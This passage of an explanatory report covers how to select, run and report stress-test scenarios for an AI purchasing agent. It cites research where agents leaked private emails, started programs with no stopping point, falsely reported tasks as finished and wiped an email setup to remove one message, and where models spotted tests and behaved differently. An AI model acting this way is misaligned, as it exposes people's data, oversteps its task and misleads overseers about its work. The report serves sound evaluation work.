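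Because the conversations are a representative sample, the researchers can also use the results to predict how often a behaviour will occur. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. The measured rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Such differences matter particularly for agents, because the researchers found it hard to simulate tools that depend on outside conditions.

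The manufacturer could replay last year's 10,000 purchasing tasks with a new model and review what it did. Reviewers might find that the model rounds quantities up or writes misleading notes to suppliers, neither of which anyone had listed. But the replay wouldn't show how the model handles a port closure if the port stayed open all year. Williams and colleagues set their own detection limit at about 3 in 100,000, and still consider tests on deliberately difficult cases crucial for rare, severe risks.

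### Letting people try to break the agents

People can change parts of the situation that no simulator designer thought to vary. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a shared chat service, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own isolated machines. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally and also tried to make them fail.

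The paper describes eleven cases of trouble. Agents disclosed private information, including records of 124 emails in one case, to people who had no authority over them. Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process). They also started background programs with no stopping point. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

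One case resembles the PocketOS deletion. Someone who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret, but the agent had no tool for deleting single messages. After looking for alternatives and asking for confirmation, it reset its entire email setup. That cut off its access to email, while the message remained on the provider's server. A designer might have listed an email outage as a disruption, but the lack of a tool for deleting single messages sounds too trivial to list. The manufacturer could now test an equivalent, such as an ordering tool that can place orders but not cancel them.

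Shapira and colleagues write that their goal was to establish that serious weaknesses exist, for which one example is enough, "not to statistically estimate failure rates." The eleven cases can't give a failure rate because nobody counted how many attempts the participants made or how many tasks the agents completed properly. The participants also pursued whatever seemed to work, and the researchers then chose representative cases. The paper describes five further cases in which the agents resisted, but 11 out of 16 is not an estimate of how often agents fail in everyday use.

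In an opinion piece in Mint, India's chief economic adviser wrote that two weeks of experiments had "produced 11 significant breaches", but one of the eleven was a model provider's service cutting off answers on politically sensitive subjects, which is more a disruption than a breach. The article also argues that the possible failures can't be listed in advance, so those who want to deploy agents widely should have to show that doing so is safe. The possible failures of aircraft and power stations can't all be listed in advance either, so this premise, though sound, can't by itself determine how much testing is enough.

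The article is only partly right that nobody predicted the failures. The participants deliberately tested familiar weaknesses, such as poor protection of private data, though the form the failure took often surprised them. This kind of exploration still depends on who takes part. Twenty AI researchers will think of different things from a warehouse clerk who has spent ten years dealing with late deliveries.

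The manufacturer could get a rough idea of what remains undiscovered by having two teams explore separately. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so if it found about half of all the weaknesses there are, the total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two teams have found 16 different weaknesses between them, which leaves an estimate of about four still undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, and neither can find a weakness that appears only under conditions the test environment doesn't include.

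## How should a chosen set of scenarios be assembled and its results reported?

Searches and exploratory tests keep adding candidates, so someone has to cut the list to a set that the company can run, repeat and explain to others. The pump manufacturer can begin by sorting its eight original disruptions by what it knows about their likelihood, because a rule that suits an event it has counted makes little sense for one that has never happened. (All the company's figures are illustrative.)

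### A worked selection

The company has counts of tool timeouts and breaks in the stock feed from its logs, and of outages at the model provider from status pages. Experts can give a range for how often a wrong price, a factory closure or a port closure occurs. There is no useful record for the faulty software update, and nobody knows how often the port closes while the stock data are stale.

The company applies a different rule to each group:

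- A counted disruption qualifies if its expected loss is at least $5,000 a year.
- A disruption with a range qualifies if the upper end is at least 1% a year and the avoidable loss is at least $100,000.
- A disruption of unknown likelihood qualifies if it would cost at least $20,000. The company assumes that it will happen, so the severity cut-off is lower than for events that experts consider rare.

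Anything that could cost $5 million or more qualifies automatically. For screening, the company assumes that the agent mishandles every disruption.

| Disruption | Likelihood | Loss | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool timeout | Counted: 100 a year | $1,000 | Test: $100,000 a year |
| Stale stock data | Counted: five breaks a year | Up to $180,000 | Leave out: a daily check prevents the loss |
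| Model provider outage | Counted: interrupts an order once in four years | $10,000 | Leave out: $2,500 a year |
| Wrong price returned | Range: 2–15% a year | $110,000 | Test: passes both cut-offs |
| Factory closure (supplier A, 14 days) | Range: 0.3–3% a year | $600,000 | Test: passes both cut-offs |
| Port closure (three weeks) | Range: 0.5–5% a year | $500,000 | Test: passes both cut-offs |
| Faulty software update | Unknown | $50,000 | Test: costs more than $20,000 |
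| Port closure with stale stock data | Unknown | $10 million | Test: costs more than $5 million |

The company once estimated that a long provider outage would cost $90,000. But staff can order by hand for ten days, so the remaining danger is that the agent restarts and repeats several orders, which would cost about $10,000. Building the test would cost $900. If the agent mishandled 30% of these interruptions, a fix would save $750 a year, so it is reasonable to leave the test out unless the failure rate is above 36%.

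The set keeps stale stock data, paired with a port closure, because the daily check might lapse during the closure. It leaves out the closure of Supplier B, which would cost the same however well the agent responded.

Two of the six selected disruptions need two versions each, which makes eight scenarios. A timeout can happen before or after the order goes through, and an update can change the unit or the currency.

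### Which choices depend on the likelihood threshold?

The 1% threshold is a judgement, so the company repeats the selection with thresholds of 0.1% and 10%. For counted disruptions, it changes the expected-loss cut-off tenfold in each direction, to $500 and $50,000.

| Disruption | Ten times lower | As set | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool timeout | Test | Test | Test |
| Stale stock data | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
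| Model provider outage | **Test** | Leave out | Leave out |
| Wrong price returned | Test | Test | Test |
| Factory closure | Test | Test | **Leave out** |
| Port closure | Test | Test | **Leave out** |
| Faulty software update | Test | Test | Test |
| Port closure with stale stock data | Test | Test | Test |

Five decisions stay the same across a hundredfold range of thresholds, so there is no need to argue about the exact threshold for those. A 10% threshold would exclude the factory and port closures, but it would be hard to defend because the factory closure's expected loss at the upper end of its range is $18,000 a year, twenty times the cost of building the test.

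A stable decision can still depend on a weak estimate. The wrong-price scenario meets the 10% threshold only because the experts set the upper end of its likelihood range at 15%. An upper end of 8% would exclude it. The faulty-update scenario stays in because the threshold doesn't apply to scenarios with unknown likelihoods, but a severity cut-off above $50,000 would remove it.

### More scenarios or more repeats?

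The company can afford 240 runs, which would cost $108. It could run its eight scenarios 30 times each, or write 16 more and run all 24 scenarios 10 times each.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a formula that favours more scenarios. If n is the number of scenarios, T the number of repeats, σ_b² the variance between scenarios and σ_w² the variance between repeats of the same one, then

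variance of the average score = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

With a fixed budget, nT is constant, so only the first term can change, and it shrinks as n grows. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeats, so running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

That advice is right for estimating an average over a large population of tasks, but the manufacturer chose its scenarios deliberately and wants an answer for each one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) notes that formulas of this kind assume tasks drawn at random from a common population, and that deliberately selected tasks may need a different model.

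The number of times a single scenario is repeated determines which failure rates a good result can rule out. This table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, calculated in the same way as the rule of three.

| Runs | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 61% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 8% |

An agent with no failures in 30 runs could therefore still fail about one time in ten. Testers should calculate these bounds from the binomial distribution. The more common formula, which Mustahsan and colleagues also use, takes the standard error as √(p(1 − p) / runs), where p is the observed rate. With no failures, p and the standard error are both zero, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail.

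Repeating a scenario also raises the chance of detecting a weakness. If the agent mishandles a scenario 10% of the time, ten runs have a 65% chance of showing at least one failure, and 30 runs have a 96% chance. Weaknesses that appear every time show up in a single run, so to find those it is better to use the runs on more scenarios.

In this case, repeating runs is cheaper than adding scenarios, since thirty runs cost $13.50 and a new scenario takes about $900 of staff time. The company could run every scenario ten times, fix whatever fails often, and spend the remaining runs on scenarios that showed no failures but have large potential losses.

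The company should write down the rule for adding runs before testing starts, or someone may keep adding them until the result looks good. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) finds that changing a statistical cut-off can change the number of tasks needed even when the tasks stay the same, and argues that a reported task budget is incomplete without the rule used to set it.

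### What the results can say

Suppose the company runs its eight scenarios 30 times each and gets these results.

| Scenario | Failures in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Timeout before the order goes through | 0 |
| Timeout after the order goes through | 2 |
| Wrong price | 3 |
| Factory closure | 9 |
| Port closure | 2 |
| Update changes the unit | 12 |
| Update changes the currency | 5 |
| Port closure with stale stock data | 3 |

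The agent failed 36 of 240 runs, or 15%. Every run contained a disruption, so it would be wrong to tell the board that the agent fails 15% of the time. If half of the 100 timeouts a year come after the order has gone through, the agent will mishandle about three of them, which is 0.03% of its 10,000 tasks. The company can't do the same calculation for the whole set of scenarios, because it has no estimate of how likely the faulty update is.

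The 15% also depends on how many scenarios of each type the testers happened to write. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three-quarters of its work is the harder task, its overall success rate is 35%. If three-quarters is the easier task, the rate is 65%. Repeating each test more times can't correct for the wrong mix.

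Some evidence suggests that deliberately difficult tests predict ordinary use poorly. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a new model's release. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before predicted the direction correctly 7 times, about as well as tossing a coin. Replaying a representative sample of conversations predicted it correctly 12 times. The study used chatbot conversations, and its difficult prompts were not meant to be representative, but the same limitation applies to a set of stress tests.

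An average can also hide the most important result. Suppose a new model fails the unit change 3 times instead of 12, but fails the port closure with stale data 9 times instead of 3. The estimated chance of mishandling the $10 million scenario triples, but the overall failure rate drops from 15% to 14%, so someone who saw only the average would approve the switch. With 30 runs of that scenario per model, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the models were equally reliable, so the company should run the scenario more often before switching. Pan and colleagues call average task success the least informative kind of record, partly because it leaves out severity and exposure.

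Even a perfect result would cover only these eight scenarios. It would give no evidence of how the agent would handle a supplier going bankrupt or a tool that can't cancel orders, and little evidence of how it would handle a port closure that lasts six weeks instead of three.

### When the agent recognises the test

An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. This is especially likely in stress tests, because an extreme scenario with invented suppliers and round numbers looks like something a tester wrote.

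Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own records into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which the company says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Voiced suspicion may also understate how often models recognise tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that they may do so more often than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports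 that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore only limited evidence that the agent didn't recognise one.

*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, which is that models behave better when they think someone is watching and so make test results too good. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was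 about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

The purchasing agent might make a similar mistake. If it thinks a wrong price is a test of whether it can spot fraud, it might refuse to deal with a supplier it would normally have asked for a correction. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for supply disruptions, so the company can't simply subtract a few points from its results to correct for it. Similarly, cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reports how often its latest model recognises tests but hardly anything about how the model's behaviour changes when it does.

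Test results are still somewhat useful when models recognise the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. This suggests that the manufacturer can trust a comparison between two models more than either model's failure rate.

#### Making scenarios more realistic

Realism depends heavily on the replies the agent gets from its tools. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tools in records of OpenAI employees' programming work, and asked a second model to pick out the real record from each pair. At first, the second model chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close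 to the 50% that guessing would produce.

The manufacturer has similar material. It can base each scenario on a real task from last year, copy error messages from its logs, and make the other details consistent with the disruption. If the port is closed, the tracking dates should slip, suppliers should write to explain, and substitutes should cost more. It can also mix in ordinary tasks so that something doesn't go wrong every time.

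The company can use timeouts to check the simulator, because they also happen in real use. If the agent mishandles 3% of timeouts in the live system but 20% in the simulator, something about the simulator is changing the result. The company can't make this comparison for a factory closure, but if the simulator gets timeouts wrong, the company should trust its other results less.

OpenAI warns, however, that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers have to repeat these checks with every new model. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic bases tests on real internal transcripts but doesn't consider realism sufficient on its own. Severe disruptions are also strange when they really happen, so an agent might mistake a real port closure for a test. In the study of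 warnings, models voiced suspicion of a test in 4.6–23.5% of real cases. The company using the agent should want it to place sensible orders whether or not it suspects a test.

### What to record

General guidance on evaluation covers part of what a report should include. Pan and colleagues recommend a written reliability case that states what the system is for, the conditions it should work in, what counts as failure, and the measurements and their limits. They also describe a draft method from NIST, the American standards agency, in which evaluators set objectives, build tests for the context, take measurements and question the evidence. Mustahsan and colleagues want reports to show how much results vary between repeats of the same task. A report on chosen scenarios also has to explain the choice of scenarios, including what the testers left out.

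| Item | Example entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Definition of failure | The production line stops, or the agent buys goods that nobody needs |
| Thresholds | All five cut-offs, who set them and when |
| Sources of likelihood | Timeouts: 12 months of logs, including retries. Port closure: five experts, upper end of the range |
| Exclusions | Provider outage: $2,500 a year. Reconsider if it interrupts an order more than once in two years |
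| Versions | Model, instructions, agent framework, tools, simulator and scoring program |
| Results | Runs, failures and upper bound for each scenario, with the potential loss |
| Realism | Share of runs in which the agent mentions a test, and failure rate for live timeouts |

The entry for exclusions is the most important to include, because without it readers can't question the decision to drop a scenario before testing. Adding a condition for reconsidering each exclusion also saves work later. For example, the provider outage would reach the $5,000 cut-off if it interrupted orders twice as often, and the company can watch for that in its logs.

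### When to choose again

Pan and colleagues write that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that teams should then retest the affected parts. For a new model, the manufacturer can usually rerun its existing scenarios. It needs to select scenarios again when something changes the likelihood or severity of a disruption, or adds a new disruption to the list.

Giving the agent permission to pay invoices would do this, because a wrong price could then cost money before any buyer saw it. So would cutting the stock of bearings, because a shorter port closure would then stop the production line. If the agent took on ten times as many orders, the outage that now interrupts one order in four years would interrupt two or three a year, and its expected loss would rise to $25,000. An incident at another company can also add a candidate scenario, as the PocketOS deletion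 added the credential mismatch.

Some changes are harder to notice. A supplier's finances may weaken over several months, or the clerk may stop making the daily stock check that justified leaving out the stale-data scenario. The company should therefore also repeat the selection on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, and confirm that every safeguard it used to justify an exclusion is still in place.
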